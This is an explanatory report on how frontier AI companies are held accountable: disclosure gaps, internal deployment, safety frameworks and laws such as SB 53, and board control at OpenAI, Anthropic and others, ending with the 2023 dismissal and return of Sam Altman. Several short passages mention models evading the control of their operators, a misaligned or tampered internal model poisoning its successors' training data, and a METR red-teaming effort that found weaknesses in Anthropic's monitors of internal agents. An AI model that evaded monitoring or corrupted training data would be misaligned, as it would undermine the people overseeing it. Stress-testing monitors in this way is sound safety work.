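# Board oversight, whistleblowing and accountability in frontier AI companies

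## What is there to hold a frontier AI company to, and who can do it?

A frontier AI company trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, also names models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Laws need a more precise definition, and California's is based on computing power. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on catastrophic AI risk, covers any developer that has trained or begun to train a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have heavier duties, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for the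 companies' staff.

Managers and researchers at these companies decide which dangers to test for, how much testing is enough and when a model goes on sale. The stakes are unusual for a software business. SB 53 requires the large developers to assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, from autonomous cyberattacks and violent crime, and from models that evade the control of the people running them. Almost everyone a wrong decision would harm is outside the company, as are most of the people who might want to question it.

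### What outsiders can see

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders then add their own evidence: users complain, academics probe the model, competitors compare it with theirs and journalists write about its failures. Kwon and Casper observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that a model that stays inside the company produces no such evidence, which leaves outsiders dependent on what the company chooses to tell them.

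Such use is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "exclusively" and counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can buy it too. The second definition is more useful for oversight, because putting a model on sale doesn't stop the company from using it to write training code.

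The systems companies use internally also differ in kind from those customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that such a model, even without being released, could distort safety research or poison the training data of its successors if it pursued the wrong goals or an intruder had tampered with it.

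The public evidence on how common this practice is comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff averaged a fourfold productivity gain from the preview version. OpenAI has mentioned that researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Charnock and colleagues collected both statements, which are informative, though neither company had to phrase them in any particular way. The practice may well grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants pointed to pressures the other way, including the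 need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

Regulators are not much better placed than the public. In the United States, nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI, where most duties begin only at release. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee companies but could compel it only if oversight were already in place. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act illustrates this problem. Officials could demand code, data and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

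Even released models come with little documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed their questions in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some 2025 scores are low even without the comparison. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

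### Law, agreements and promises

If an outsider finds out what a company did, whether anyone can act on it depends on what obligations the company had and to whom.

Some duties come from law, much of which is general. Corporate, employment and fraud law apply to an AI company as to any other. AI-specific law is recent. Besides SB 53, it includes the European Union's AI Act, which gives the European Commission enforcement powers from August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company cannot opt out of a statute, though it can dispute the wording. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both depend on terms such as "extensively", which Kwon and Casper complain nobody has defined.

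Other duties come from binding agreements, such as contracts and settlements, which the other party can enforce. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of California and Delaware when it restructured. An agreement can cover matters that no statute does, but outsiders usually have to persuade one of the parties to enforce it.

Companies have also made voluntary promises in blog posts, at summits, in testimony and above all in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model gets close to them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the early ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In these frameworks, the company names threats such as biological weapons,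 cyberattacks or models that replicate themselves or automate AI research. For these it sets capability thresholds, points at which a model could enable catastrophic harm. It commits to testing the model during training and before and after release, in ways that draw out its full ability, and to guarding the weights more closely and adding safeguards as the model approaches a threshold. In the early frameworks, companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and they remained free to revise their policies.

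At least 12 companies had frontier AI safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by independent experts. The update says these frameworks describe tests and measures that developers "intend to implement". Australia's government added in its summary of the update (2025) that implementation can be mixed.

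Law, agreement and promise have begun to overlap. Signing the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to meeting the AI Act, is voluntary, and Meta declined. Kodama and Chen point out that Meta must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. SB 53 goes further by requiring every large developer to publish a framework covering a list of topics and to comply with it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before that law, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law.

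The company still writes most of the standard, so a vague framework is easy to obey. Because the heavier tier begins at $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for a single violation cannot exceed 0.2% of a covered company's revenue for the previous year. Repeated violations would cost more, and the company would also suffer embarrassment.

### What accountability requires

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as some actors having the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they met them, and to impose sanctions if they did not. This requires a standard, information about what the powerful did, and the power to impose sanctions. If one is missing, the other two achieve little. A regulator that can impose heavy fines but lacks information has no basis for imposing them, and a well-informed public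 with no standard to invoke can only complain.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats account-giving as an obligation towards someone in particular, who can ask questions and pass judgement. A system card posted on a website can supply material for accountability but does not meet this test on its own, because the company picked the contents and nobody is entitled to a reply. For Bovens, consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the person who finds the fault need not be the one who imposes them. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste, and they leave it to parliament to press the minister responsible. Much of the oversight of AI companies has to work the same way, with an employee or a journalist finding the fact and a court or regulator acting on it.

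The two accounts disagree about vetoes. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact, and they class a power to block decisions in advance as a check instead. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences. The distinction matters more for frontier AI than for most industries, because part of the worry is about harm that nobody could reverse, and a fine after such an event would be of little use. Sanctions can still deter people who expect them, but someone with a veto can stop a release that the threat of a penalty has failed to deter.

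Grant and Keohane distinguish two groups to whom the powerful may be accountable, those who entrusted them with their position and those whom their actions affect. Company law is built almost entirely on accountability to the first group. A corporation's directors make up its board, which oversees management and usually appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation or charity they serve. In an ordinary company, this mostly means looking after the shareholders' interests. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, directors must balance shareholders' interests with that purpose. They must therefore consider the public's interests, but PBC status does not give the public a seat on the board or, in general, a right to sue.

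### Who has what

A whistleblower is a current or former employee who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Retaliation is dismissing or otherwise punishing someone for raising a concern. An audit is an independent examination of a company's records, systems or conduct against a stated standard. It is broader than an evaluation, which may test only a model. The table gives each group's usual position, leaving aside the special powers that particular companies or statutes create.

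| | Information | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Can question executives and demand documents, but rely heavily on what executives tell them | Fiduciary duty, the company's purpose, its safety framework | Dismissing the chief executive; sometimes delaying a release |
| Employees | First-hand, often limited to their own part of the work | Law, company promises, their own conscience | Little directly; they can report, refuse or resign |
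| Journalists | Sources and leaked or public documents | Past statements by the company, public expectations | Publicity |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever access the company grants | Technical tests, the company's own thresholds | Critical findings, where they are free to publish |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony, once someone has brought a case | Law and binding agreements | Damages, orders, penalties |
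| Regulators | Reports that the law requires, plus any powers of inspection | Statutes and the rules made under them | Fines and orders |

Across the rows, the people who have information about a company tend not to be the ones with power over it. Employees know the most but are the least able to act on what they know. Courts have the strongest tools but can't use them until someone brings a claim that the law recognises. Regulators depend on the company's own reports. Under SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risk, normally every quarter, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independently verifying them.

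Evaluators can examine a company's systems in depth if the company gives them access. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This gave METR better information on the subject than any regulator is known to have had, but Anthropic could have refused access.

### Can companies govern themselves?

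Defenders of self-governance argue that the people who built a model know more about it than any official does, and can withdraw it or tighten a safeguard in days. Legislation takes much longer. Bommasani and colleagues recall that Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, but the United States made belts compulsory in new cars only in 1968. A model can pass through several versions in a few months, and may change continuously inside a company, so a yearly or quarterly review always examines something slightly out of date. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made a related case about algorithmic discrimination, looking to codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection within the private sector because legislators were reluctant to act and industry held the information. Reputation may also help. Charnock and colleagues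 suggest that a company will improve its practices to be seen as the best in its class, especially once a competitor has shown that it can be done.

Sceptics answer that companies under commercial pressure will break promises nobody can enforce. Testing takes time, and BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off between thoroughness and speed to market. Stix and colleagues think the pressure could grow if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The leading company could then use its best model to extend its lead, and each week of caution would set a company back further. Some evidence also suggests that reputation alone is a weak incentive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how far each company chooses to prioritise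 it. The criteria changed, which makes Meta's fall harder to interpret, but companies would probably vary less in how much they disclose if they shared a strong incentive to be open.

The sceptics have the stronger case on enforcement and the defenders on expertise, though the defenders' case is less complete than they suppose. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand the risks of a technology this new. They propose to "trust but verify", which means using what the company knows and having someone independent check it. Even Katyal's private remedies depend partly on the state, because a promise not to punish whistleblowers protects employees much better if they can enforce it in court.

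## What powers do the boards have over safety?

A board can overrule the chief executive on almost any matter, including the release of a model. Whether it would do so for safety reasons depends largely on who chose the directors and whose interests they have to serve. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses them. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake chooses some of them, and the founders' votes decide most of the others. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body above them, and founders hold special voting rights in the companies that run them.

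### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the PBC that builds and sells OpenAI's models. This arrangement dates from the October 2025 restructuring, in which the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The concessions appear in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware (together, the restructuring agreements). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups, has reviewed them point by point. Although the campaign regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, it thinks several of the terms are worth defending.

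The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Investors therefore cannot vote their own candidates onto the board. They could not easily buy that right, because the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. The PBC also needs that approval to change its mission or to sell or merge material assets. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for Class N, so that they have some time to object.

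The nonprofit owns a stake in the PBC worth close to $200 billion, which is meant to pay for its charitable work. If a delayed launch lowered the PBC's value, the nonprofit would have less to give away, even if none of its directors lost money.

OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain considers this rule the most important of the concessions.

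Suppose that two more months of tests would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger of skipping the tests, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to. They could still argue that the delay would hurt the mission, for instance by letting a less careful competitor get ahead, so the rule leaves more room for commercial reasoning than its wording suggests. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as being about safety and security.

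The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) predates the restructuring and began with much weaker powers, as it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 with nine members: four directors and five of the company's technical and policy staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, led it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors, so he was helping to review the work of a company he ran.

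By September 2024 Altman was no longer listed as a member of the committee. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent under a new chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would have the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the committee and the board disagreed.

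The restructuring agreements go further by giving the SSC, now a committee of the nonprofit's board, a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to halt a model's release. Its chair may attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer. The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost, which matters because the committee's directors are part-time. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to this oversight.

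OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution in which the nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know whether the company must ask for approval before every major release or whether the committee has to step in to stop one. They also don't know whether the approval right covers models still in training or used only internally. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not added the committee's power to halt a release to its safety framework, last updated in April 2025.

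A more basic weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When Not For Private Gain reviewed them in September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly all the people meant to oversee the company, including Altman, were also running it. The agreements require these directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board, which may help them recognise a conflict of loyalties but doesn't remove it.

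The attorneys general had partly anticipated this problem. They required OpenAI to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. In September OpenAI had not yet named one, and the two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) who led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joins the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, and will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI. Having a second such director is an improvement, but directors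 who sit on both boards still outnumber those who sit only on the nonprofit's.

### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's directors have a stricter written duty, because they must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, and none of the published descriptions of Anthropic's charter includes a similar rule.

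Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes their backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which originally let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also advise the board and the company's leaders but do not run the business.

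In October 2026, Anthropic published the registration document for its stock-market listing, known as an S-1, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The balance of power changed before the listing. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the document. In the first draft, the trust had control and the founders had no special share. A later draft gave the founders a special share, Class F, with a fixed 50.1% of the vote on matters that stockholders decide.

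The company now has five classes of common stock. The table below draws on summaries in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| F | A company called Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
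| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of special matters |

Public investors therefore have at most 49.9% of the vote on general matters. Issuing more Class A shares would not change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide it alone. If no majority forms, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

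NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, which is the usual count. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* gives a more precise account. The trust elects three directors by itself. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections because they hold 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

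The trust's formal power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, and a controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, which helped the founders gain a say over the trust's fourth seat.

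In a dispute between the trust and the founders, each side might be able to count on three directors, and the seventh would decide. The founders cannot fill that seat with their own candidate because the trust makes the nomination, but the trust cannot remove a seventh director who sides with the founders. The trust elects three directors and shares control over a fourth, so it does not fully control the board.

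The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Reuters does not report that this committee can stop a release by itself, a power that OpenAI's SSC has.

The rules for changing or abolishing the trust also appear to have changed since the listing. Before the listing, stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed, and the required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. Critics worried that a few large investors might reach that threshold. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of the company's charter at that time, identified the voting thresholds but described them as only slightly reassuring. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all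 seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one of the co-founders can therefore block the trust's dissolution, but the trustees cannot.

The founders' special share has no fixed expiry date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which the share lapses and its holders receive nothing for it. Class A holders would then elect the directors that the trust does not elect. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace the board at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

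### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a conventional listed corporation. Alphabet's board therefore has final authority over Google DeepMind's models, and its directors are also responsible for a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube. Shareholders elect the directors, and no trust or nonprofit appoints any of them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which have given them a combined majority of the votes. The directors may take safety into account, and a sensible board would, since a disaster would cost Alphabet a great deal, but they have no separate duty to the public that could outweigh the company's interests. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its prospectus when it went public in 2004, but the words were not legally binding, according to La Nación.

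At Meta, power is even more concentrated. Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive, chairs the board and holds shares with extra votes that let him choose the directors. The directors who could overrule him on launching a model therefore owe their seats to him. Other shareholders can put proposals to the annual meeting but cannot outvote him. Reuters reports, for example, that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise child safety at its meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. Courts can still review how a founder keeps control. Legal 500 reports that a recapitalisation meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control has been challenged in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company law disputes.

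xAI now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX went public in 2026 with a share structure that, according to Reuters, concentrated power in Musk. A dispute about the safety of an xAI model would therefore end with a board over which he has great influence, at a company that also launches rockets.

Anthropic has borrowed from this tradition. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the New York Times as a model. The resemblance is limited because seven people share the founders' vote at Anthropic, and none of them can use it to fill the trust's seats.

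### If a safety team wants a launch stopped

A safety team might believe a new model needs two more months of testing while the chief executive wants to release it next week.

At OpenAI, the team would take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from its safety and security staff. If the committee agreed, it could require the public benefit corporation (PBC) to halt the release, even if Altman objected. The PBC's board could also overrule him, and its directors would have to disregard the lost sales. If they refused to act, the nonprofit could replace them. The committee's members serve on the nonprofit's board, and most of that board's directors also sit on the PBC's board. If those directors wanted a more compliant committee, shareholders could not vote them out. The attorneys general would be the main check, because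 removing the committee's powers would break the restructuring agreements.

At Anthropic, neither the trust nor any known committee can stop the launch directly, so the team would need the votes of four of the seven directors. If the three directors elected by the trust want to wait and the three elected by the founders do not, the seventh decides. If that director sides with the chief executive, the trust will be one vote short, even if it replaces its own three directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either, because it acts only through its choice of directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación much the same and added that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board. If the seventh director sides with the trust, the board can stop the launch and, as a last resort, dismiss the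 chief executive. The founders could then dissolve the trust, but only if all seven founders and enough of the other voters agreed.

A team at Google DeepMind that wanted a delay would go up an ordinary chain of command. If the head of the division refused to wait, Google's chief executive could overrule the decision. If the chief executive also refused, only Alphabet's board could intervene. The board has full legal power to do so, but its directors would be deciding in Alphabet's interests, and Page and Brin could use their votes to replace them. Nobody in this chain is responsible for representing people outside the company who might be harmed.

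OpenAI therefore has the strongest formal check of the three, and the only one that can be used without a vote of the full board, but its directors are also the least independent of the business. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but less directly involved in launch decisions, and a safety team could not count on them to act in the week before a launch. Replacing directors takes time, so the trust's influence probably depends on having already chosen the right people.

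### Can investors undo these arrangements?

The case for these structures is that a conventional board may have to put money first even when other concerns matter more. Gadinis gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their fiduciary duty by refusing, even if they thought him a bad owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have taken such worries into account. At an AI company, the same conflict could arise over a profitable launch, and Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Investors who buy shares after such a warning have less reason to complain if the company does so.

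Sceptics doubt that these protections would survive a serious conflict with shareholders. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported this view from Harvard Law School just as Anthropic began the process of listing. The usual precedent is OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned five days later after pressure from investors and staff who had no vote on the matter. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. This was good news for investors, but less clearly so for anyone counting on the trust to restrain the company.

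The founders' share has weakened the simplest version of the objection, because outside investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters or dissolve the trust unless every founder agrees. In 2024 TIME saw Google's and Amazon's money as the most likely source of pressure, but their shares generally carry no vote. However, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights in a fight over whether to hold back a model. Mowshowitz reads the registration document the same way.

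Anthropic's founders and employees also have a large financial stake in the company. When it listed, each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion between them. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken the personal motive somewhat, but they still face the pressure of a share price that falls in public whenever the company announces a delay. Anthropic's structure protects the founders' judgement from the market quite well, but it offers much less protection against mistakes in that judgement.

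OpenAI may face a similar test if it goes public. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers for a listing, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The Class N powers look safer, because the nonprofit must notify the attorneys general before it agrees to weaken them. The campaign's summary of the agreements lists no such requirement for changes to the contract that gives the SSC its rights, and the two parties to that contract have nearly identical boards.

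A listing could also help outsiders. Gadinis expects public companies to reveal more because securities law requires it and investors keep asking questions. For example, the public can now read seven drafts of Anthropic's share structure.

In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Founders and investors could not vote to remove this requirement. It would do less about who picks the committee's members. If a similar law also covered a company like Meta, the founder could still choose the directors who sat on the committee.

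## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove Sam Altman in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had clear legal authority to do so, and no shareholder could overrule it. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

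### The four votes

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Three other directors had resigned earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. That required four votes, so the independent directors could act only if Sutskever joined them.

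Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for some time. He testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Republic World, citing an earlier deposition, reports that his document was 52 pages long.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors believed, among other things, that he had kept important facts from them.

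### Five days in November

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the board voted on Thursday, November 16, to remove Altman and chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Murati had told directors of her own doubts about him.

At about noon the next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked whether he could do anything to help, according to China Entrepreneur's *How did a CEO dismissed for "lack of trust" return to the board?* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to keep his job under the new chief executive. He resigned within hours,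 and three senior researchers followed him.

Altman flew home to San Francisco the same day and began organising his return from his house, which he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes this from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Altman told them his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reports. Several investors pressed for Altman's return. On Saturday, journalists reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

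Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. By then Murati, his replacement, was trying to rehire him, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Two other executives had reportedly turned down the job, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had declined to discuss a possible merger with OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team.

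On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides agreed on Tuesday, November 21, that Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman would also return, but neither would regain his board seat. D'Angelo stayed as a director, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. The old directors secured Altman's agreement to an independent review of what had happened. On November 29, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

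### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority of the four remaining directors, and no court had ordered them to do anything. But they could not make OpenAI's 770 employees work for the chief executive they chose. If nearly everyone left, the board would still control OpenAI's contracts and model weights but would have hardly anyone to use them.

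Many of those employees also had money at stake. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could generally sell them only when the company arranged it. In November 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Journalists reported during the crisis that the dismissal had endangered the sale, which went ahead after Altman returned. The independent directors held no equity, which freed them from a conflict of interest but meant they were asking employees to risk a loss they did not share.

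The 745 signatures on the letter show that staff wanted the crisis to end on Altman's terms, but not necessarily that they thought he was honest. Some who signed did not trust him. Murati testified that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). It is hard to know how many people signed because of the money, but some had other reasons. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a similar reason in a court report carried by SarkariForms. She feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner has said that employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return with a new board or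 the end of OpenAI, and that many feared retaliation if they did not support him.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat and almost no warning of the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "Surprises are bad" in an interview the Monday after the dismissal. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal. According to The American Bazaar, the subsidiary could have hired Altman, Brockman and potentially a large part of the staff.

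Employees who resign in protest usually give up their salaries, and one who resigns alone achieves little. Because Microsoft was ready to hire them, OpenAI's employees could leave together and continue the same work under Altman. Each person who said they would leave made staying less attractive for the others. OpenAI also got computing power through its deals with Microsoft, so any new chief executive would have needed Microsoft's goodwill.

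Hiring OpenAI's staff does not seem to have been Microsoft's first choice. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he worried that a mass departure would be bad for both companies, and that he helped Altman return. Altman told staff afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so it is impossible to know how many would have carried out their threat to leave. Losing a few dozen leading researchers might have been enough to cripple the company, and the directors had no safe way to test the threat.

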